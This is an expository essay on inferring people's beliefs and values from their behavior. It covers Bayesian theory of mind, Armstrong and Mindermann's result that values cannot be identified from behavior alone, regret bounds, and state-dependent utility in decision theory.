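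A driver's behavior can also be ambiguous when the driver sees clearly. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) note that a car moving at constant speed may be on an open road or in flowing traffic. Their system turns one second of a driver's motion into up to 100 candidate maps of the road ahead, each with a probability, and combines the maps from all the drivers in view. When four drivers were waiting at a junction, the system correctly inferred that a car was passing where the automated car couldn't see.

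On recordings from a busy intersection without traffic lights, the system classified 72 percent of the hidden squares correctly, compared with 68 percent for the method of Afolabi and colleagues adapted to several drivers. But on occupied squares, which matter most for a car about to pull out, the older method was right 83 percent of the time and the newer one 66 percent, because the older one tended to call squares occupied.

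Like the older method, the newer one has no term for what a driver wants, so it will also make the wrong inference when a driver stops to answer the phone.

### When the driver may be wrong

The table for the two roads also depends on the assumption that the driver knows whether the right road is blocked. Suppose instead that the driver's belief is correct 90 percent of the time, and that the driver acts on it. When the right road is clear, a driver in a hurry now goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.14. That is almost three times the earlier probability of 0.05, because one such driver in ten wrongly thinks a tree is in the way.

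| Right road | Person wants | Prior | Chance of left | Prior × chance | After the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | scenery | 0.06 | 0.945 | 0.057 | 0.12 |
| blocked | speed | 0.14 | 0.860 | 0.120 | 0.25 |
| clear | scenery | 0.24 | 0.905 | 0.217 | 0.46 |
| clear | speed | 0.56 | 0.140 | 0.078 | 0.17 |
| total | | 1.00 | | 0.473 | 1.00 |

The probability that the road is blocked rises to about 0.37, compared with 0.44 for a driver who always knew whether it was blocked. The probability that the driver likes scenery rises to about 0.58, compared with 0.63. The difference is largest when the radio reports that the road is clear. The probability that the driver likes scenery then rises only to about 0.73, compared with 0.89, because there is a 26 percent chance that this driver was misinformed, and a misinformed driver's left turn is no evidence of liking scenery.

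The turn is most directly evidence about the driver's belief. It doubles the probability that the driver thinks the road is blocked, from 0.26 to 0.52, and the observer learns about the road only through that belief. If the driver's belief were no more accurate than a coin flip, the probability that the road is blocked would stay at 0.20 after the turn, while the probability that the driver likes scenery would still rise to 0.44.

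This is the practical use of the factor for what the person can see. If the observer notices that the driver had an open view down the right road, a reliability of 99 percent may be reasonable, and "likes scenery" reaches 0.87 once the road proves clear. If a truck was blocking the driver's view, something nearer the coin flip is appropriate. But the observer must get the reliability from somewhere, and one left turn can't supply it. (Algorithms like that of Reddy, Dragan and Levine try to recover false beliefs from behavior, including false beliefs about the dynamics.)

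### When both the world and the values are unknown

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that comes closer to the observer's full problem. The player has to reach a treasure chest behind a colored barrier. Passing the barrier requires an amulet, which only one of several wizards has. A computer-controlled figure knows which wizard has it, but the player doesn't know which chest the figure is trying to reach. The player can spend one point to watch the figure take a step, three to take a step alone, or five to ask a wizard.

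In their model, the player considers every combination $i$ of a goal and a belief that the other figure might have, gives it a probability $p_i$, and works out the expected cost of watching:

$$Q=\sum_i p_i\,(c\,T_i+C_i)$$

Here $c$ is the number of points the player loses by watching for one step, $T_i$ is how many more steps the player would need to watch if combination $i$ were true, and $C_i$ is how many points the player would then lose in finishing. Suppose that each step of watching loses one point and that finishing without watching would lose 35. If the other figure needs the amulet too, four steps of watching will reveal the right wizard and reduce the loss from finishing to 20 points. If it wants an open chest, two steps will reveal this, but the player will have learned nothing about the wizards and will still lose 35 points in finishing. At even odds, the expected loss from watching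 is 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 37, or 30.5 points, so the player should watch. If the chance that the figure needs the amulet falls to 10 percent, the expected loss rises to 35.7 points, and the player should act without watching.

Across four experiments with 298 players after exclusions, the time people spent watching correlated with the model's predictions at 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers had set every parameter in advance. For a version of the model that included costs but left out the other figure's goals, the correlation was 0.33 to 0.67. In an earlier version of the game, which Ying, Truong and colleagues described in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), players on one map stopped watching after about four steps, when the other figure was clearly heading for a chest that had no bearing on what they needed to know. Players had to infer the figure's goal to judge whether its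 path could teach them anything.

Players sometimes watched a figure who didn't know the answer instead of the expert. They did this when there were few wizards and the figure stood beside one of them, because where it went after asking would show whether that wizard had the amulet.

Ying and colleagues measured how long people watched but not what they concluded, so the game supports joint inference only indirectly. It also offered just three chests as possible goals, and the players knew who was an expert. Even so, people watched more than the model predicted in all four experiments, perhaps because they were less sure of their reading of the other figure than the model assumed.

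Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, asked for the conclusions themselves, in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. In one story, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. They may want it badly, the nearest knife may be far away, or they may be close enough not to mind. The model gives the pair a single utility: the value of the food, minus physical effort, minus a discomfort equal to

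$$\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

where $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much action $a$ exposes the two to each other, $I$ runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for an intimate one, and $\gamma$ sets how fast intimacy removes the discomfort. A language model supplied the other things the pair could have done and scored each for effort and risk.

Some participants knew the pair's relationship but not how much the pair liked the food or where the knife was. When two people in a formal relationship shared bites, these participants concluded both that the food must be very appealing and that a knife must be hard to get. Their conclusions were weaker when the pair were close friends or a couple. Other participants, who knew how hungry the pair were and had to judge the relationship, took shared bites as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair were very hungry or the knife was far away. These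 everyday judgments show explaining away, the pattern at the fork.

The model's correlations with these judgments were about 0.99, but they compare averages over many people and stories, so they don't show how well the model would do on a single story. In every experiment, participants were also told either what the pair wanted or what their relationship was, so no one had to infer desire, relationship and surroundings together.

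### Programs that infer beliefs and desires

Programs have the advantage that researchers can test them on simulated people whose thoughts are known. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places on a map, some of which they wrongly believe to be closed. A neural network received a pedestrian's past trips and part of the current one, and estimated the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. It then used those estimates and the current path to predict the destination.

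The network predicted destinations better than otherwise similar networks. When the researchers edited an estimated belief to mark a place as closed, the network lowered the chance of a trip there, as it should. But it was poor at finding false beliefs. It scored 33 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its finds that were correct. That score had fallen from 40 percent early in training as the network concentrated on destinations. A version without beliefs predicted destinations almost as well. Training a system to predict what people do may therefore do little to make it infer their beliefs correctly.

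The network detects false beliefs mainly from changes of habit. If someone stops going to a café they often visited, they may wrongly think it has closed. This inference is sound in the simulation, where each pedestrian's preferences never change, but a real person may have grown tired of the coffee. Doering and colleagues also trained the network on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which no record of real behavior contains, and they don't claim that behavior alone would be enough to recover them.

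Other programs use language models so that researchers don't have to write out the possible beliefs and goals by hand. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something that each sees from a different side. A language model predicts what the person would do for each target they might have in mind, and the robot favors the targets whose predictions match what the person did. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is for someone with a given goal and belief. These methods still assume a planner, but it is now inside the language model. It may reflect real human habits better than softmax choice does, but it is much harder to inspect.

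*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of what to infer. The program starts with a few mental variables and adds another, such as a belief, only if the gain in certainty justifies the extra complexity. It achieved the best results at the time on several theory-of-mind benchmarks, where each question has a correct answer. The same rule would go wrong in the example of the driver at the fork. After the radio report, an observer who ignores false beliefs is 89 percent sure that the driver likes scenery, while one who allows for them is 73 percent sure. The rule would leave out false beliefs because the simpler model gives a more certain answer.

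Every program of this kind is also limited to the explanations it can generate. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, gives the example of someone who has never heard of the postal service and watches a person push an envelope into a box. No familiar goal explains the action. Uchiyama suggests that people treat such a failure as a cue to stop guessing at hidden thoughts and consider that the world may contain a mechanism they don't know about, which they can then investigate by trying things out. No experiment yet supports this proposal, but it does identify a real gap in Bayesian theory of mind, whose formula can only redistribute probability among explanations already on the list.

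### From one value to another

People care about many things that their behavior never touches. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, though nobody has watched this stranger avoid one. The confidence comes from other values. The stranger presumably wants to stay healthy and knows that scorpions sting. De Font-Reaulx proposes that a machine could reason in the same way, from values it has learned or that people have told it about to values it has never seen anyone act on. The value of an outcome $o$ is its own appeal plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

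$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The impact is the expected value with respect to $x_i$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't, using the person's own probabilities. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine lowers her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The impact of being vaccinated is −4 − (−10), or 6 units. If the time and discomfort of the shot amount to a loss of 2 units for her, she should get it. For a neighbor who gives the flu the same ratings but thinks the vaccine does nothing, the impact is 0, so the neighbor should skip the shot.

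An observer who reasons backward from Miriam's choice alone still can't separate her beliefs from her values. If the observer sees her get the shot and knows that getting it is a burden of 2 units to her, the observer learns that her dislike of the flu multiplied by the drop in risk she expects is more than 2. She may dread the flu and expect the vaccine to help a little, or mildly dislike the flu and expect the vaccine to help a lot. If she says how much she dreads the flu, the observer can use that to narrow down her belief about the vaccine. Otherwise, the observer needs to know her beliefs to infer how much she dislikes the flu from the burden of the shot.

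The method also raises the question of whether a machine should act on what a person wants or on what they would want if better informed. For example, someone might want to smoke only because they falsely believe that smoking is harmless. More data wouldn't answer this question, and De Font-Reaulx leaves it open.

### How much rationality the view assumes

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning in which a person's actions are optimal given their beliefs. This assumption is more lenient than rational expectations, because people can be badly wrong about the world and still count as rational. But it still requires them to notice what is in plain sight, draw the right conclusions from it, and plan efficiently, with at most softmax errors.

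Baker and colleagues think the assumption that people act rationally may be close to the truth for walking to get food, which people and their ancestors have done for a very long time. They are more doubtful about the choices that behavioral economists study, where people often depart from the rational standard. They suggest that onlookers may assume rationality there too, which would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising. If so, a machine could match people's judgments of others almost perfectly and make the same mistakes they do.

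The five animations that Baker and colleagues set aside show how the assumption works. As they explained in 2011, the student in these animations starts at the right-hand end of a building and walks around the left side to check the far spot, although the right side is always shorter. This route is inefficient whatever he believes about the trucks and whatever food he likes. An onlooker might say that he likes the view on the left, is wrong about the distance, or plans badly, but the model includes none of these possibilities. An observer who considered them would still have to choose among them, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that watching the student can't settle which kind of planner he is.

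## The view that behavior alone cannot fix values

Watching the student for longer might not reveal why he walked the long way around the building. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has perfect knowledge of the environment, including its dynamics, and of the person's whole policy. The only thing this observer doesn't know is what the person wants. Seeing another action would teach them nothing, because they could already predict it.

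In their model, a person is a pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward function, with rewards between −1 and 1, that together produce the policy $\pi$:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

For simplicity, the policy assigns exactly one action to each state. A pair is *compatible* with a policy if it satisfies the equation. The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 12 and having to name the first, which could be any number because the second can make up the difference.

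### Every reward function fits every policy

For any reward function $R$, we can define a planner $p$ that returns the person's policy $\pi$ no matter which reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$, so $R$ is compatible with the person's behavior.

A driver who always takes the river road may therefore love rivers. The same driver may hate rivers and have a planner that chooses whatever the driver wants least, or care only about owning a boat and have a planner that ignores that desire. Behavior constrains the planner almost as little as it constrains the reward function, because any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function. This includes a perfectly rational planner, since any behavior is optimal for someone who wants to do exactly that.

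Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Values are not identifiable from behavior if any planner, meaning any way of turning values into actions, is possible. Rational people's values are also somewhat ambiguous, but an observer can remove much of the ambiguity by watching them in enough environments with different dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that more environments may not help when people are irrational.

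The gap also shows up in Bayes' rule. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

The last factor is how plausible each planner was to begin with, and the left side cannot be calculated without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise.

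### Three explanations that nobody would accept

Some of the compatible pairs are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call three of them degenerate. They write $-p$ for the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$, so a negative planner pursues the opposite of what the person wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent, $p_\pi$: returns $\pi$ for any reward function | 0 everywhere | wants nothing, and turns left anyway |
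| greedy, $p_g$: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$: 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | wants to make each turn for its own sake |
| anti-greedy, $-p_g$: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$: −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | dislikes every turn, and makes it for that reason |

All three accounts predict the commuter's behavior perfectly, but an agent trying to help would act very differently depending on which it believed. The commuter forgets every Friday that the bridge is shut. If the commuter wants nothing, the agent has no reason to do anything. If the commuter wants to do whatever they do, the agent should help them reach the closed bridge. If the commuter dislikes whatever they do, the agent should try to stop them from going anywhere they normally go.

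A mild version of the greedy explanation can arise in practice. De Font-Reaulx warns that a program given data on Miriam getting her flu shot may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, when she only wants to avoid the flu.

### What acting on the wrong values can cost

The usual measure of such mistakes is *regret*, which is the value of the best policy for a reward function minus the value of the policy the agent followed:

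$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^{*}_{R}-V^{\pi}_{R}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret for a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. Their robot gets high readings when it stands in the shower. It could suspect these readings and bake cakes instead, but then the readings for cakes might be the faulty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to an agent that learns from people, by treating a person's behavior as a possibly faulty signal of what the person wants. Whatever policy the agent follows,

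$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

There is always some reward function for which the agent loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

This is because every reward function $R$ has a negation, $-R$, and a policy worth $v$ under $R$ is worth $-v$ under $-R$. When the policy's regrets under the two are added, $v$ cancels, leaving the difference between the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve under $R$. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of this difference.

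Suppose an agent has to choose a road for someone. Left is worth 1 and right −1, or the other way around, and the agent can't tell which. A wrong choice loses 2 units compared with the right one. Flipping a coin loses 1 unit on average in either case, and any other plan loses more in one of the two cases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which is valuable. An agent that doesn't know which state is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

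The bound describes the worst case for an agent that can't rule out any reward function, including ones no human has ever had. It doesn't give the probability that anything will go wrong. On the other hand, the loss of half assumes that the agent hedges well. An agent that pursues only $R$ will do as badly as possible if the true reward function is $-R$.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

In science, many theories fit any given set of observations, and scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann expected this preference to help here too, and were surprised that it didn't. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

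Suppose the shortest program for the true pair $(p,R)$ takes a million bits. Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy $\pi$. A short extra piece of code can then say "ignore the input and return $\pi$" and attach a reward of zero, which gives the indifferent pair. Another short piece of code defines a reward function that runs $\pi$ and returns 1 if the action matches. The greedy planner is a simple loop that looks for the largest number. If the extra code takes 200 bits, none of the degenerate pairs needs more than 1,000,200. In general,

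$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code, and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. The inequality covers every compatible pair, including whichever one is simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always within $c$ bits of the simplest possible explanation.

The pair $(-p,-R)$ is even easier to build, because it takes only two minus signs. Many route-planning programs look for the path with the smallest total distance. Someone who mistook the distances for rewards would conclude that the program always picks the route with the lowest reward. The code is the same under both readings, so its length can't show which is right.

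Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. They need that condition because complexity depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and every other pair is extremely long. Defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and so do the other two with a suitable planner. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would favor the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's would favor the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but a combination that used the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

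### Whether the true explanation is more complicated

An explanation within 200 bits of the simplest can still be far less probable than the simplest, because an observer who prefers short programs normally halves the probability for each extra bit. If the true pair were itself the simplest, the observer would choose it over the degenerate pairs. The observer would prefer a degenerate pair only if some program shorter than the true pair, say 900,000 bits long, could generate the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann believe such a program exists, but they present this as a conjecture and support it with arguments that they call mostly qualitative.

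One argument is that describing human biases takes a great deal of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to specify the size of every such effect correctly, while the greedy pair contains no information about biases because it treats everything a person does as perfectly rational.

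They also argue that what counts as a bias depends partly on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A pair that matches a person's judgments therefore contains information about that person beyond what is in the behavior. Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from mistakes.

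These arguments make a good case that the true pair is complex, but human behavior is complex too. The comparison depends on whether the shortest program for that behavior can leave out the person's wants and planner. If one part of the brain represents what a person wants and another works out how to get it, the shortest program may well contain both. The degenerate pairs would then consist of that program plus some extra code. Similarly, someone could put the whole history of the universe into a single law that lists every event, but the shortest way to produce the list would probably be to run the real laws from the starting conditions. Few people think the possibility of such a law is a reason to doubt that simplicity helps physicists.

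It's far from obvious, however, that the brain is built in two such parts. If behavior comes from a large collection of habits and impulses, the shortest program for it may have no part that corresponds to a reward function. The conjecture is therefore open, but the result about $(-p,-R)$ doesn't depend on it. Even if the shortest program did divide into two parts, the observer would still have to decide whether the person seeks or avoids what the reward function's numbers stand for.

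### Complete knowledge of the world, with values left open

The theorem describes an observer who knows everything about the world and about how people act in it, but for whom every reward function is still possible. An agent in that position would have no trouble predicting people, because all compatible pairs lead to the same predictions. In principle, then, an agent can know the world completely without knowing what people want. (Whether this would give it a reason to let people switch it off is a separate matter.)

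Armstrong and Mindermann assume knowledge of the world at the start, to keep the effects of learning out of the problem, but a real agent has to learn it. An observer can learn the visible consequences of actions by counting how often each one follows. But an observer who sees a driver turn left and concludes that the road to the right is blocked has already assumed something about how drivers choose.

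### A driver who may reverse every choice

The observer at the fork assumed that the driver chooses well. Suppose the observer now considers it equally likely that the driver has a reversed planner, which takes each road with the probability that a good planner would give the other road. This is the negative planner $-p$, because with two options, applying softmax choice to $-R$ swaps the two probabilities.

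| Right road | Person wants | Left, if choosing well | Left, if reversing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | scenery | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| blocked | speed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| clear | scenery | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| clear | speed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A left turn is now equally likely in all four rows, so the probability that the road is blocked stays at 0.2 and the probability that the driver likes scenery stays at 0.3. Even if the observer were certain that the driver wanted speed, the turn would be no evidence about the road, because the two "speed" rows have the same average.

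The observer can learn something without being certain about the planner. With a 10 percent chance of reversal, the left turn raises the probability of a blocked road to 0.38 and of a taste for scenery to 0.56, not far below the 0.44 and 0.63 for a driver who is sure to choose well. With a 90 percent chance of reversal, the same turn lowers these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.09. Uncertainty about the planner weakens the evidence about both the road and the driver's values.

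Suppose the observer wants to find out which planner the driver has, and the radio reports a fallen tree on the right road. A driver who chooses well goes left with probability 0.95, and one who reverses choices goes left with probability 0.05, so a left turn makes it 95 percent likely that this driver chooses well. The observer can then learn about the road from the driver's next turn. But the observer is assuming that nobody wants to end up in front of a fallen tree. If drivers who love dead ends were just as common, the left turn would be no evidence about the planner. The assumption is very safe in practice, but it is about values, and the observer needed it to learn about the planner, and so about the road.

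An observer can get around this problem without knowing the planner if they have records from days when the road's condition was visible. Suppose drivers at this fork go left on 95 percent of blocked days and 30.5 percent of clear days. A left turn then raises the probability of a blocked road to 0.44, whatever the drivers want and however they plan. Afolabi and colleagues got their probabilities for braking in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the whole policy, could do the same. But the method fails for a fact that no record shows, or when drivers face a situation unlike the recorded ones. The observer then has to predict behavior from a theory of why people act as they do.

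Opposite aims can make behavior ambiguous, just as opposite planners can. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied people who reason perfectly and learn from the choices of those before them. Their motivating example is a Texas highway with a high road and a low road. Depending on conditions that nobody knows for certain, either Houston drivers should take the high road and Dallas drivers the low one, or the reverse. Seventy percent of the drivers are going to Houston. If everyone knew the conditions, 70 percent would take the high road in the first case and 30 percent in the second, so an onlooker could tell which case it was. But each driver has only a private hint and the record of earlier choices, and beliefs can settle at a level where the same share takes the high road in both cases. From then on, drivers learn nothing from other drivers'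 choices, which Smith and Sørensen call confounded learning. They show that it doesn't require a special choice of numbers, and that beliefs close to such a level can converge to it.

The same behavior can also fit different accounts of what a person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's internal model as only *partially identified*, meaning that behavior narrows the possible models to a set but not to a single one. An observer can therefore predict only a range of actions that the agent might take in new conditions.

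### How people judge each other anyway

People work out one another's aims every day, and they often agree about what those aims are. Hardly anyone would think that the Friday commuter enjoys closed bridges, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. People's agreement doesn't show that these assumptions are correct.

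A more practical reply is that no real observer has the whole policy, and people's readings of each other help predict what they will do in situations nobody has observed. Saying that a driver likes rivers predicts which way they will turn at a fork they have never reached, while saying that they want to do whatever they do predicts nothing there. This gives an observer with limited data a good reason to reject the degenerate pairs, but not the pair $(-p,-R)$. A driver who hates rivers and always acts against their own preferences will also take the next river road. Because $(-p,-R)$ makes the same predictions as $(p,R)$ everywhere, no test of behavior can distinguish them.

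### What weak assumptions can do

An observer can rule out the negative pairs with a modest normative assumption, that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. The same assumption rules out the indifferent pair, in which people want nothing. If the observer also requires a reward function to be much simpler than the behavior it explains, that rules out the greedy pair too, because its reward function contains the whole policy.

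Less extreme errors are harder to exclude. The commuter gets most of what they want whether the Friday detour is a lapse of memory or a weekly treat. Methods that learn people's biases from data need further assumptions to decide such cases. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes several forms these assumptions can take, including a prior probability for each pair, a rule that people are fully rational, and an assumption based on details of the person or the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

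*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what one weak assumption lets an observer infer about a person's preferences. The person is still finding out what they like, for example by trying different kinds of movies. The assumption is that their average regret per choice shrinks toward zero over time. It doesn't specify how they learn or which mistakes they make.

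Under this assumption, an observer can learn which action is best by a simple method. At each step, the observer assumes that the person values only the action they took last time. If the person's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, an agent that acts on these guesses has a total regret of at most $1+f(T)$. For example, if the person's regret over 1,000 choices is 20, the agent's is at most 21. The observer's guess is close to the greedy pair's reward function, which rewards whatever the person does. It works here because a person who learns ends up choosing the best action nearly all the time.

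But this assumption isn't enough to recover the whole reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of guessing the reward function, there is some learner for whom the error never becomes small. Someone who always picks thrillers over comedies may like them slightly more or much more, and the choices look the same. An agent that knows only the person's favorite has little basis for predicting what they will choose if thrillers become expensive.

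The observer can learn more under a stronger assumption. If the person follows softmax choice and their estimate of their own tastes converges to the truth, the observer can use how often they choose each option to recover how much they like it, except for a constant added to the value of every option. When choices play out over many steps, some ambiguity remains even if the person follows softmax choice exactly. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior then determines the reward function only up to a quantity attached to each state.

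### Looking inside the head, and listening

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only what a person does. Knowing how the person reaches a decision might narrow down the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has three kings and two tens, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Both explanations fit her call, although her belief about Bob's cards and her wish about who wins are opposite in the two cases.

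If Alice were a program, one could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. The two versions look very different, but only if one trusts that the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that, and the variables in Alice's brain have no labels. One could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, which in real life would probably settle the question. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret her behavior this way are already relying on many normative assumptions.

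Even complete knowledge of a mechanism can leave values open. Armstrong's early post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until somebody outside flips a switch, and then press another. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. The program is fully known, so choosing among these interpretations requires a rule for deciding which parts of a mechanism count as wants. A human brain offers much more to work with than this agent does, and neuroscience may well make some rules far more plausible than others, but someone would still have to choose one.

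The other source is what people say. If the commuter reaches the closed bridge and says "not again", that is a good reason to call the detour a mistake. *Normative assumptions* starts from the rule that people's statements of regret are accurate, and suggests extending it to other things they say. This rule is a normative assumption because speech is also behavior. A person whose planner reversed everything would complain about the things they liked, so their words, like their driving, would fit $(-p,-R)$.

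Assuming that people usually mean what they say seems much less risky than assuming that they act rationally, and it applies to exactly the cases where their rationality is in doubt. But what people say about themselves isn't reliable enough to settle every question about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that the order of survey questions can change what people say they value.

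## How much ambiguity remains when people act rationally

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't identify a person's values because any planner might be at work, including one that reverses every choice. Economists and statisticians who study rational people have found that some ambiguity remains even when a person makes no mistakes, so watching for long enough may not reveal the person's values. This ambiguity is much smaller than the ambiguity in the theorem, though, and the right extra data can often remove it.

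### A bet on the weather

Suppose someone chooses among bets that depend on tomorrow's weather. A rational bettor picks the bet with the highest *expected utility*,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x_s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the bettor's probability for weather $s$, $x_s$ is what the bet pays in that weather, and $u(s,x)$ is how much the bettor values receiving $x$ in weather $s$. Now take any other probabilities $q$ that are positive for the same kinds of weather, and multiply each utility by $p/q$:

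$$\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right]=\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x_s)$$

The $q$ terms cancel, so every bet keeps its expected utility. A second bettor with beliefs $q$ and the adjusted utilities would choose the same bets as the first from any list.

For example, suppose a bettor is indifferent between receiving \$10 if it rains and \$10 if it stays dry. The bettor may think rain has a 50 percent chance and value the money equally in either case. Or the bettor may think rain has a 25 percent chance but value the money three times as much when it rains, because they will need a taxi. The two bets are then equally good, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. An observer who wants to learn about the weather from this bettor can't tell from the indifference alone whether the bettor's forecast is 50 percent or 25 percent.

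### Prizes that are worth the same in any weather

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1950s, assumed that how much a person values a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world. With this assumption, a rational person's bets determine a single set of probabilities. The economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann pointed out that the probabilities would no longer be unique without it. Savage was aware of this difficulty, according to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016).

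The assumption also requires someone to decide which prizes count as the same. A payment of \$10 in any weather is constant in dollars, but for the bettor who needs a taxi, a payment of \$10 in rain and \$30 in dry weather is constant in value. The bettor's indifference implies a 50 percent chance of rain if the observer treats the flat \$10 as the constant prize, and 25 percent if the observer treats the varying payment as constant. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, show that a puzzle Savage had blamed on working with a simplified "small world" has the same form, with two equivalent descriptions of the same preferences treating different bets as constant.

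*The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the assumption that a prize has the same value in every state of the world "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". Someone's bets can show that they prefer \$20 to \$10 in any weather, but not whether money matters three times as much to them when it rains, because valuing money more in rain affects their bets in exactly the same way as believing more strongly that it will rain.

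For many bets, it is probably harmless to assume that money is worth the same to a person whatever the outcome, since the result of a foreign football match hardly changes what \$10 is worth to most people. The assumption is least safe for events that matter a great deal to the person, such as illness or losing a job. Someone who buys a lot of flood insurance may expect a flood, or may know how badly they would need the money after one.

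Schervish and colleagues propose separating a person's beliefs from their utilities with hypothetical bets in which an auxiliary experiment, such as a coin flip, decides both the prize and the state of the world. One such bet might be "heads, it rains and you get \$10; tails, it stays dry and you get nothing", and another might pay the \$10 in the dry case instead. The coin sets the probabilities, so the bettor's own forecast doesn't affect the choice. A bettor who needs a taxi when it rains would choose the first bet, and one who values money equally in any weather would be indifferent. Once the observer knows the utilities, they can infer the beliefs from ordinary bets. Schervish and colleagues prove that this method yields a unique state-dependent utility, a result similar to one that Karni published in 1985.

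But a coin flip can't decide whether it rains, so the observer has to ask the bettor to imagine the choice, and relies on what people say as well as what they do. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also uses what a person would prefer conditional on each state of the world. These hypothetical preferences yield a probability and a state-dependent utility, but the pair isn't unique.

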